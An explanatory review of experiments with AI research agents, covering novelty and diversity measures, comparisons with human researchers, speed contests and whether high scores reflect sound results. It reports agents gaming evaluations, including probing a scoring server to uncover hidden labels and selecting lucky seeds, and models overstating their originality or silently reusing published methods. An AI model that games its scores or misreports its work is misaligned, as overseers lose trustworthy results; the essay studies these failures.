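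So the general idea was already in print, though this particular scoring rule may not have been. Shin and colleagues' paper was more than a year old by the time of the experiment, so Claude could have learned the term in training. People could also have given the term to the agents. Anthropic published the starting directions along with the project's code. *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research*, an automatic summary of that code, describes an agent that takes ideas from a file called Idea.md. The summary lists five baselines, none of which is overlap density, but it doesn't reproduce the file, so it doesn't show whether the agents were given the term.

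The August experiment made this sort of question easier to answer because Chen and colleagues required agents to discuss at least five earlier works in the short paper that accompanied each method. These citations don't prove where an idea came from, but a reader can start by checking them.

### Whether a new combination is a new idea

All five methods use familiar parts, but that shouldn't by itself count against the agents, because the same standard would rule out a great deal of human work. Artiles and colleagues cite a long tradition of treating creativity as recombination, including Arthur Koestler's account of it as joining previously unconnected frames of thought.

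The program AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Those rules are short and, in one mathematical sense, already determine everything the program worked out. Finzi and colleagues argue that AlphaZero still learned a substantial amount, because a learner with limited computing power cannot see all the consequences of the rules at once. Similarly, researchers may know every published method in a combination without having noticed that the methods work together.

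Being unpublished is too low a bar, because concepts can be combined in so many ways. Artiles and colleagues identified 273 recurring concepts in a collection of 16,068 papers about language models. There are 3,353,896 ways to choose three of those concepts, so nearly all the combinations are missing from the collection, most of them probably because they make no sense. A more useful measure would pick out combinations that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to think of.

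### Measuring what researchers are likely to think of

Artiles and colleagues built such a measure from papers published at major AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. A language model summarised each paper's methods and split the summary into short statements, each describing one technique or mechanism. A clustering program then grouped similar statements from different papers. Each group became an "idea atom", a technique or mechanism that recurs across the literature. An average paper contains about 3.4 of them.

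The coherence score estimates whether a set of atoms could plausibly belong in one paper. To calculate it, the team trained a small network on lists of the atoms in real papers, shuffled into random orders, to predict each atom from the ones before it. For a set S of n atoms, the score is the average log probability that the network gives them:

C(S) = (1/n) × Σ log p(atom t | earlier atoms)

The availability score, A(S), estimates whether any existing group of researchers is in a position to think of the combination. It draws on the psychological idea of availability, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The team listed the atoms each author had used, hid a few, and trained a second model to match the hidden atoms with the rest of that author's list, so the model learned which concepts tend to appear in the same person's work. For a new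 combination, it finds the authors whose work fits best and takes the median of their similarity scores. The median is safer than the single best match because some authors work so broadly that one of them could make an unusual combination look ordinary. The broadest author in the collection had used 145 of the 273 atoms.

Unavailability is the negative of this score, U(S) = −A(S). To combine it with coherence, the team converts both to z-scores, which express how many standard deviations a value is above or below the average, and ranks the combinations by:

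F = (1 − β) × z(coherence) + β × z(unavailability)

The parameter β sets how strongly the ranking favours unlikely ideas. Suppose one combination has z-scores of 2 for coherence and 0 for unavailability, while another has 1 and 2. With β = 0, only coherence counts, so the first combination ranks higher, with a score of 2 against 1. With β = 0.4, the second ranks higher, with 1.4 against 1.2. With β = 1, coherence has no effect on the ranking.

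Artiles and colleagues checked whether availability measured anything real by testing it on 2025 authors who were missing from the training data. For each author, they chose three atoms that the author had used in separate papers but never together. The model had to match each combination to the right author, using the rest of that author's work. It ranked a correct match above an incorrect one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to match authors to their actual 2025 papers, the figure was only about 56%. Availability therefore carries some information about what people are likely to think of, but it is imprecise for any one person.

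### The test on 2025 papers

The harder test was whether the scores could predict combinations researchers had not yet published. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything using only papers from before 2025, which left 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible combinations of three. They ranked these combinations, kept the top 10,000 (0.875%), and checked how many of the 2,424 combinations found in 2025 papers were among them.

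With β = 0, the ranking used coherence alone and ignored availability. The shortlist contained 762 of them, or 31.4%. A random shortlist would have contained about 21, so the ranking did 35.9 times better than chance. Most of the 762 were repetitions, since in 733 cases the same three atoms had already appeared together in an earlier paper.

The more relevant cases are the 1,411 combinations that appeared in no earlier paper in the collection, which Artiles and colleagues call strictly novel. A shortlist based on coherence alone included 29 of these, against about 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to unavailability, with β = 0.4, raised the number to 40, or 3.24 times chance, but reduced the total number of 2025 combinations found from 762 to 453.

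The method still found only 40 of that year's 1,411 new combinations, or under 3%. Both settings clearly beat chance, but the evidence that availability helped is weaker, because it rests on 11 extra hits at the best of eleven values of β. At higher values the method found fewer new combinations, and at β = 0.9 it found none of any kind.

Judge Decoding, a 2025 conference paper on speeding up text generation, ranked 1,489th on coherence alone and first out of 1.14 million combinations when β was 0.5. A reviewer had called its approach novel.

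This test counts a combination as a success only if people published it within a year, yet the measure is meant to find combinations that people are unlikely to propose. The best finds may therefore be counted as failures, along with many bad ideas. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would follow the predictions for much longer.

An idea can also have low availability even though people have considered it. The score relies on publications, so it misses ideas that researchers had but never published, including ones they tried without success. Artiles and colleagues warn that it also cannot distinguish an idea nobody has thought of from one that a field avoids for ethical or safety reasons.

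The measure would test the April agents' ideas better than their PGRs do, but Artiles and colleagues applied it to published papers and newly generated proposals instead. It might also be too coarse. Atoms record which concepts a method uses but not how it connects them, so the two versions of overlap density could have nearly the same atoms even though their steps differ.

Its main limit, which Artiles and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can only recombine concepts already in the literature. A vocabulary fixed at the end of 2024 has no atom for epiplexity, so no value of β could have led to a method that depends on it. The test on 2025 papers has the same limit, because it translated those papers into the older vocabulary before counting what was new.

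## How widely the agents search

Running more agents doesn't necessarily produce more ideas. Copies of the same model have the same training, so if they also get the same problem and background reading, they tend to start with the same approaches. Nine agents may then test dozens of versions of one familiar method, which can raise the score but is unlikely to turn up an idea people haven't considered.

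### Measuring the spread of ideas

Wen and colleagues tracked the spread of ideas in the April experiment with Shannon entropy. They had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (training a model on its own predictions), data filtering and ensembles. At each step of the run, they calculated how evenly the active agents covered these families. If pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i, the entropy in bits is:

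H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Nine agents in nine different families have an entropy of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven work in one family and two in another, the entropy is much lower:

−(7/9) log₂(7/9) − (2/9) log₂(2/9) = 0.28 + 0.48 = 0.76 bits

The entropy is zero if all nine agents work in the same family. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of families, which is 9 if each agent works in a different family and 1.7 if seven work in one family and two in another. Wen and colleagues call it entropy collapse when parallel agents converge on a few families.

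The measure depends on how finely the families divide the field. Nine agents could try nine different kinds of data filtering and still have an entropy of zero. The measure also looks at each step separately, so agents that moved together through all eleven families would score zero at every step.

### Vague directions in April

In April, the team of agents without research directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, and finished with a PGR below 0.7. The agents with vague directions continued to try more varied methods, improved faster and finished with a PGR of 0.97.

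The pool of ideas that Claude wrote in advance also leaned towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this skew but did not remove it.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, and the directions gave the agents expert hints, such as a suggestion to use interpretability tools, as well as variety. Giving all nine agents the same good hint would have helped separate the two effects, but they don't report trying this. Variety probably explains at least part of the gain, since the undirected agents pursued similar ideas, but the experiment can't show how much.

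### Convergence in August

The August experiment gives less reason to think that diversity matters. For each alignment failure, Chen and colleagues had an agent draw up seven to ten families of methods from the literature. They then measured entropy over a moving window of 41 methods. Entropy averaged about half its maximum and drifted slightly downwards, while scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did.

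On most failures, the agents settled on one kind of training, usually the most common one in published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used self-distillation, which trains the model on non-sycophantic answers it generated itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, however, the agents switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once it scored better.

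The set-up encouraged some of this convergence. All five agents assigned to each failure read the same literature survey and leaderboard, and the limit of 30 minutes on one GPU made reinforcement learning impractical for most methods. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that the way agents interact can also make a group converge too early. But sharing results probably helps the agents too, so isolating them could do more harm than good.

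The flat entropy curve doesn't show whether a broader search would have done better, because there is no broader search to compare it with. The agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and Chen and colleagues interpret this in their appendix as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive one. But entropy was nearly as high later, and the best score so far tends to rise fastest at the start of any search, because a higher score is harder to beat.

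A more direct test used teams of five agents working on jailbreaks, with seven runs for each kind of team. When the agents started from five different human-written ideas, their entropy was initially 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 bits when they shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, entropy was near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3 for every kind of team, and the varied starts had not improved the scores. The starting ideas were specific proposals that agents could abandon, whereas the April directions were vague and kept the agents apart for longer. The August result therefore mainly shows that variety at the start may not last, and it gives little evidence about the effect lasting variety would have had.

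*FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for machine-learning research agents, offers some support for both results. When different agent systems used the same language model, the ones that explored more diversely tended to perform better. When the system stayed the same and the model changed, diversity was not decisive, and abilities such as reasoning and coding also mattered.

### Requiring novelty

Chen and colleagues also tried forcing the agents away from familiar methods. In two extra runs, an agent could train a model only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated its proposal above 60 out of 100 for surprise. A rating from 21 to 40 meant an obvious combination of standard techniques, and one from 61 to 80 meant something most researchers would not think to try. Agents could revise and resubmit rejected proposals any number of times.

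With the filter, the best sycophancy method had a novelty score of 64, up from 39 without it. For power seeking, the score rose from 42 to 66. Some of that increase may reflect proposals that appealed to AI judges, since the agents had unlimited attempts to satisfy one. On the benchmarks, the method found with the filter beat the one found without it for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking.

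The Petri audits, which use newly invented conversations, gave different results. The novel method for power seeking was much safer than the unfiltered one at every conversation length. The novel method for sycophancy was worse than the unfiltered one and only slightly better than no training at all, despite its higher benchmark score. With one filtered run per failure, the evidence is weak, but it shows that agents can leave the dominant literature when the rules require it and sometimes find a better method outside it.

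### Counting distinct ideas

Artiles and colleagues measured repetition without sorting ideas into families. In 300 separate calls, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 their list of 273 idea atoms and asked it to choose three that would make a novel and feasible combination.

To count the distinct ideas, they used the Vendi score, which extends the effective number to ideas that partly overlap. Two ideas have a similarity of 0.2 if they share one atom, 0.5 if they share two and 1 if they share all three. The score arranges these similarities in a 300 × 300 matrix, takes the matrix's normalised eigenvalues λᵢ and calculates:

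effective number = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The result is 1 if all the ideas are identical and 300 if none overlap. Claude's 300 ideas were equivalent to only 56.5 distinct ones, and 96% of the 300 shared at least two atoms with another idea.

| How the 300 ideas were chosen | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Claude, separate calls | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, separate calls | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one long call | 182.7 |
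| Claude, one long call | 197.9 |
| Ranking that favours coherent but unlikely combinations | 225.2 |
| Random choice | 250.4 |

Much of the repetition came from generating the ideas in separate calls. When Claude wrote all 300 ideas in one call, it could see what it had already proposed, and the effective number of ideas more than tripled. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a similar effect with product ideas from GPT-4o. In that study, diversity fell sharply when each idea came from its own session, and rose when the prompts included different personas and functional constraints.

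A high effective number is not enough to show that a set of ideas is good. Artiles and colleagues ran ten ideas from each of four sources (separate calls to Claude, separate calls to Gemini, the ranking and random choice) through an automated research program that refined them, ran small experiments and wrote reports. Random choice had produced the greatest diversity, but a blind AI judge ranked the reports from its ideas lowest on average.

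The program also changed the subject of some ideas. Only 2 of Claude's 10 ideas involved interpretability, but 8 of the 10 finished reports did. For Gemini the number rose from 4 to 5, and for the ranking it stayed at zero. The same Claude model ran the program for all three sources, so that model's preferences alone can't explain the difference. Artiles and colleagues think Claude's ideas were already close enough to interpretability that repeated refinement moved them towards it. Ten ideas per source is a small sample, but the shift resembles what happened to the jailbreak teams, which soon converged despite their different starting points.

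### Can volume replace taste?

Research taste is the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them. Anthropic argues that agents may not need much of it. If experiments are cheap, agents can run many of them and "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached more directly. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that if taste is judged only by how well the chosen directions turn out, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity".

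Trying many ideas helps most when good ideas are fairly common in the region the agents search. Suppose 1% of ideas are good and an agent team tries 150 of them independently. The chance of trying at least one good idea is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. If repetition reduces the 150 to 28 distinct ideas, the chance falls to 25%. If only one idea in 10,000 is good, even 150 distinct ideas give only a 1.5% chance.

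Chen and colleagues' sycophancy runs show how much the results depend on which training ingredients agents can use. The agents limited to ordinary supervised fine-tuning could construct any training data they liked and proposed more methods than the agents in any other run in the comparison, but they finished last, with a best score of 4.5%. Adding a term that trains the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised the best score to 18.7%. With no such restrictions, it reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps are large. The researchers removed the useful ingredients deliberately, but agents that never thought of them would be in much the same position. The result also suggests that converging on self-distillation was sensible for sycophancy.

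*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly whether generating more ideas widens the search. Agents read papers published up to the end of 2025 and wrote research proposals, which the team compared with papers from 2026. On average, the proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. Making the sets of proposals up to 17 times larger raised this figure only slightly before it levelled off. Assigning topics made the proposals more varied but did not bring them close to the human level.

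The proposals that matched no human paper seem to have been mostly weaker ideas, not good ones that people had missed. Zhong and colleagues had reviewers rate proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. For expected success, the human papers scored about 70 out of 100, proposals that matched a human paper scored 54, and those with no match scored 47. However, reviewers can underrate unfamiliar work. The agents also couldn't run experiments and learn from them, and the study did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

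Running many experiments also becomes less practical when each one takes longer. Each training run took under two hours in April and about 30 minutes in August. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) points out that other machine-learning experiments can take days or far longer, so agents can propose many more candidates than anyone can test. It trains a separate model to choose which candidates to test, which in effect brings research taste back into the process.

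Agents are not yet reliable at choosing which ideas to pursue. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank five small experiments for each of several recent papers, then ran nearly all of them. The agents' top-ranked experiments were better than random picks, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the experiments the agents had written down first. The proposals also overlapped. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check, whether they worked alone or as a team. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers had required them to explore for a minimum amount of time.

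The evidence is more favourable where agents get quick feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert's result on eight research tasks. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On tasks like these, the best models may already have good research taste, and so have less need to make up for poor taste by making more attempts.

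Jaffe and Sherburn also explain why adding agents differs from giving one agent more time. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more hardware only allows more experiments in each round. The 800 hours of work in April came to about 89 hours per agent, and the agents could learn from one another only as results arrived.

Agents that reach good ideas still need a way to recognise them. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on their leaderboards, using a scale on which lower scores are safer. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle, and searching further added little that the audits could detect.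 The team audited only four methods for each failure, so it can't tell whether the gains stopped or became too small to measure.

When proposals have no score, someone has to judge them directly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. When models judge proposals only this well, generating more proposals mostly creates more work for the people who have to choose between them.

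## How the agents' ideas compare with those of human researchers

The August experiment includes the most direct comparison so far between agents' ideas and people's. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten alignment failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a training method that would do well on the same benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. They could use AI assistants to find papers and help with the write-up, but the idea had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures.

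The team implemented each idea as written, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored the idea the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

That average includes some easy wins. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents only had to beat zero or the score of a disqualified idea. On the other four, five agents took 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea, which nobody had tested or tuned. The agents scored roughly 150 methods in up to 48 hours, so at an even pace they would have tried about 27 by that point, compared with about four human ideas per failure.

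The scoring put untested ideas at a disadvantage. Because it used a geometric mean, an idea that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero, and a badly chosen learning rate could be enough to cause that. An agent that got a zero could change the setting and try again, but a human proposal got only one chance. The researcher who proposed the best human idea for deception anticipated this, describing the settings as starting values to tune and warning that too small a change to the model would score zero "just like a broken one".

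Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the agents' best-of-150 scores are biased upward and researchers at leading AI companies might have had more incentive, time and resources to come up with something stronger.

### What the human ideas looked like

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were nearly the same. The model, Gemma-2-2B, states a fact correctly when asked neutrally but contradicts it under pressure. Both methods train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question, using its own honest answers as targets. Both also include examples in which the user's claim is true, so the model doesn't just learn to contradict people.

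The agent's version, Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, puts true and false claims into otherwise identical prompts, so only the truth of the claim determines which response the model should give. It also trains the model on formatting instructions to protect its ability to follow them. The method closed 82% of the gap. Neither the agent nor the human researchers invented the central mechanism, which the human proposal credits to earlier papers, including a 2025 paper by Alex Irpan and others that had already tried it on the same Gemma model.

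The AI judge that rated proposals for surprise also scored the human ideas no higher than the winning methods from ordinary agent runs. The human ideas received 36 out of 100 for surprise on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' methods. But the researchers had one day to find something that would raise a score on the first attempt, so it made sense to adapt published work carefully. Their ideas may be a poor guide to what they would produce in a year of their own research.

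Chen and colleagues also launched 30 new runs that started from the human ideas. In each run, the agents had to implement one idea faithfully and give it a fair try before moving on. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The team suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

This finding is narrower than it sounds because every agent, with or without a human idea, first read a survey of the human literature. The experiment therefore tested only who should choose the starting point. A human idea can't add much if it is close to what the agents would have tried anyway, as it was for deception.

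Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. AI companies already work in roughly this way, according to the *Technical primer*, a November 2026 overview from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

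### Two questions without a score

A benchmark defines success, which researchers often have to do for themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents without a benchmark. They took a central research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

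Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those accepted. By contrast, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts at an autonomous paper, including three that broke down during implementation or evaluation. A venue that required AI first authors accepted the fourth.

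One of the two NeurIPS questions was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the examples it was given. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 in credits for model use, a separate GPU budget, and web access.

The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The authors also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons why the agents later fell behind.

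The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. They relied on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked. The agent working on tables tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents' in-house reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents added caveats and made smaller claims instead of redesigning the experiments. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

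The agents also did not start over when an approach failed. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then spent more than 100 hours on a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind it had looked for.

The agents also misjudged their resources. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time.

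Finally, the agents strayed from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. Trehan and Chopra list similar problems, including implementations that drifted from the plan under pressure and agents that lost track of context during long tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents began with their most ambitious and novel hypothesis, tested it on too little data, dropped it and moved on to a safer one. These early rejections matter most to anyone hoping that agents will find unfamiliar ideas, because an agent that works this way will end up with a less interesting idea, however good its first one was.

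The team repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the original result was due to the set-up. Opus had underspent, but this agent used the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing the one it chose. It did find a dataset in which the data had changed naturally, whereas Opus had mostly altered data artificially. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution.

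### Could the graders have been biased?

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could have lowered the scores. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, and readers can check the page counts and the reliance on artificial data for themselves. Before the experiment, the team asked 12 collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in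 errors they couldn't fix.

The small sample is a bigger problem, because two papers can't represent AI research. The AI reviewers also never saw a good paper, so nobody knows whether they can recognise one. In addition, the rules required each agent to submit a paper. If agents had been allowed to report that they found no answer, they might have had less reason to present a failure as a discovery.

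### A human method the models had not seen

The research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the model had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test was scored but still required a new idea.

The human technique came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model learning to program through reinforcement learning usually gets one score per attempt, such as pass or fail, which doesn't show which part of the code was wrong. But the programming environment often also produces text, such as error messages. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) turns this text into detailed guidance for the whole attempt. The model acts as its own teacher, so the method doesn't need a stronger model.

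Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing method, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared results at similar training times and counted only the changes that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

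Both models made their work sound more original than it was. They described their new mechanisms at length, though these had little effect. They barely mentioned the earlier methods that their own reasoning showed they had drawn on. An agent's account of its own originality is therefore weak evidence, and someone has to compare the method with the literature.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up on it. Neither model matched the original SDPO, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text, so coming up with the idea was evidently not the only difficulty.

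The test compares the agents with a human success that Epoch selected after the fact. Many research teams use 3,000 GPU-hours without inventing anything as good as SDPO, so a low score doesn't show that agents are worse than a typical team with the same budget. The agents' attempts when they had the paper are stronger evidence against them, because a competent researcher could probably get a published method to work from its description. Fable 5 may have been at a disadvantage, since Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

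### Speed contests

Agents have done better in public contests to train a small model as quickly as possible. In one, entrants train a model to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled pictures, in the shortest time on a single GPU. An AI system from the company Hiverge set the record of 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5 reduced it to 1.83 seconds, not counting tricks that lowered the measured time without speeding up training.

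Most of its runs arrived at the same idea of starting training on shrunken images and enlarging them in stages. This trick is standard in contests that use larger images, but no public CIFAR-10 entry had used it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which could not improve on the record, had both considered the trick but never tested it. Opus listed it as an option but wrongly believed that an existing entry already used it.

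A second contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, allows a closer comparison between models. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a version in which agents try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The company tested 18 models in 153 runs, each lasting up to eight days and without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed in their best run.

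| Model | After 24 hours | At the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models arrived at the same winning ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or mistook their own programming errors for flaws in the idea. Grok 4.5 discarded a useful technique twice in this way. Stronger models repeated tests that had borderline results and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the setup had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together.

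In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 2,930 steps, fewer than the human best of 2,990. By August the human record had fallen to 2,600, and no model in the larger experiment beat it.

Public records of other discoveries are just as uneven. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026, with AI credited for 15 of the 36. Mathematical results also seem to be coming faster. But seven long-running measures of algorithmic efficiency, including both speed contests and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, showed no clear change of pace through August 2026. AI companies may be keeping some of their improvements secret. Finding one more flaw in a large program may also be easier than beating every previous entry in a contest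 that people have worked on for years.

### What separates success from failure

A score clearly helps, because an agent can see from it that an approach has failed. The agents in the shadow evaluations were slow to accept failure even when their reviewers repeatedly pointed it out. But Epoch's agents had a score and still made almost no progress, and the efficiency records have some of the clearest scores in computing.

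Newer models do better. The nanoGPT results show this most clearly because every model had the same task and hardware. The improvement seems to come from more careful experiments, since the weaker models had similar ideas. But a better model isn't enough on its own. Fable 5 led the nanoGPT comparison and improved the CIFAR-10 record, yet it made no gain in Epoch's test.

The remaining difference is that Epoch's task called for a mechanism the models had not read about. In August, the agents adapted published remedies for well-known faults, and on CIFAR-10 Fable 5 borrowed a technique from a related contest. The parts of the mechanism Epoch's task needed were familiar, since nearly all the agents' sycophancy methods in August used some form of self-distillation. But the models did not take the further step of using error messages as the teacher's extra information.

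This explanation fits the results best, but the time each test takes could account for some of the same pattern. A CIFAR-10 run takes two seconds and an August training run took 30 minutes, so an agent could test many wrong ideas. The kind of reinforcement learning Epoch used takes longer. Separating the two explanations would require giving one model two tasks with equally quick experiments, one that a known technique solves and one that nothing in the literature solves.

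Agents may also have good ideas that don't appear in their finished methods. Opus 4.8 had the winning CIFAR-10 idea on its list, Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, and the agents in the shadow evaluations discarded their boldest hypotheses first. If agents are discarding good ideas because they test them carelessly, better experimental habits could make their results more original even if their initial ideas stay the same.

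## When a high score is not a sound result

Careless testing can also make a poor idea look good. Suppose an agent reports that MDL Curriculum has a PGR of 0.68 because the student learns reliable patterns before it trains on the noisier labels. That result is sound only if all of the following are true:

1. The number is correct. The scorer used the right labels and a fair baseline.
2. Neither luck nor a shortcut produced it. A new training run would score about as well, and the student did not get its answers from a quirk of the data.
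3. The claimed mechanism produced it. If the same examples in random order worked equally well, the curriculum would not be the reason.
4. It holds elsewhere, on other data and larger models.
5. It answers the question asked, which here is whether the method would help people supervise AI more capable than themselves.

It makes sense to check the score and rule out luck and shortcuts first, because an improvement that isn't real doesn't need an explanation.

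### A correct score with the wrong baseline

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one GPU to train small base models for a particular benchmark, such as one for school mathematics or programming. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, produced models that averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the original base models, an apparent gain of nearly 16 points.

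The untrained models often lost marks for putting their answers in the wrong format. One scored 8.5% on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would earn 25%. When the team put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the average rose to 18.1%. The agent's gain over that baseline is only about 5 points. The scoring was correct in both comparisons, but most of the agent's larger gain over the models without examples probably came from teaching them how to present an answer.

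### The shortcuts agents found in April

Wen and colleagues had tried to remove shortcuts from their data, but the agents found other ways to get a high PGR. In the coding set, for example, the researchers had balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess the label from the problem's difficulty.

On the maths data, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it could judge a solution by whether its answer matched the most common one. The team had collected the coding solutions from many language models to avoid favouring one model's style. An agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were right more often. Agents also wrote tests and ran the code instead of judging it.

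These methods use neither the weak teacher nor the strong student's own knowledge, so a high PGR obtained this way is no evidence that a strong model can learn from a weak one. They can still be good ways to check a solution, as when programmers run code to see whether it works. The out-of-distribution tests did not expose the problem. Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on the harder problems, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns.

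Two other hacks exploited the scoring server and could work on any dataset. In the first, an agent trained a method with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. In the second, an agent changed its answer to a single test question and checked whether the PGR went up, which revealed the hidden label. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, each extra correct answer adds 0.005 PGR, so the immediate gain from five is small, at most 0.025. With unlimited submissions, though, an agent could repeat this until it knew every answer.

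None of the authors had predicted these hacks. When the authors patched the environment, the agents found new hacks, and no practical cap on submissions stopped the agents. This gives little reason to think anyone can list every possible hack in advance.

### How often agents cheat

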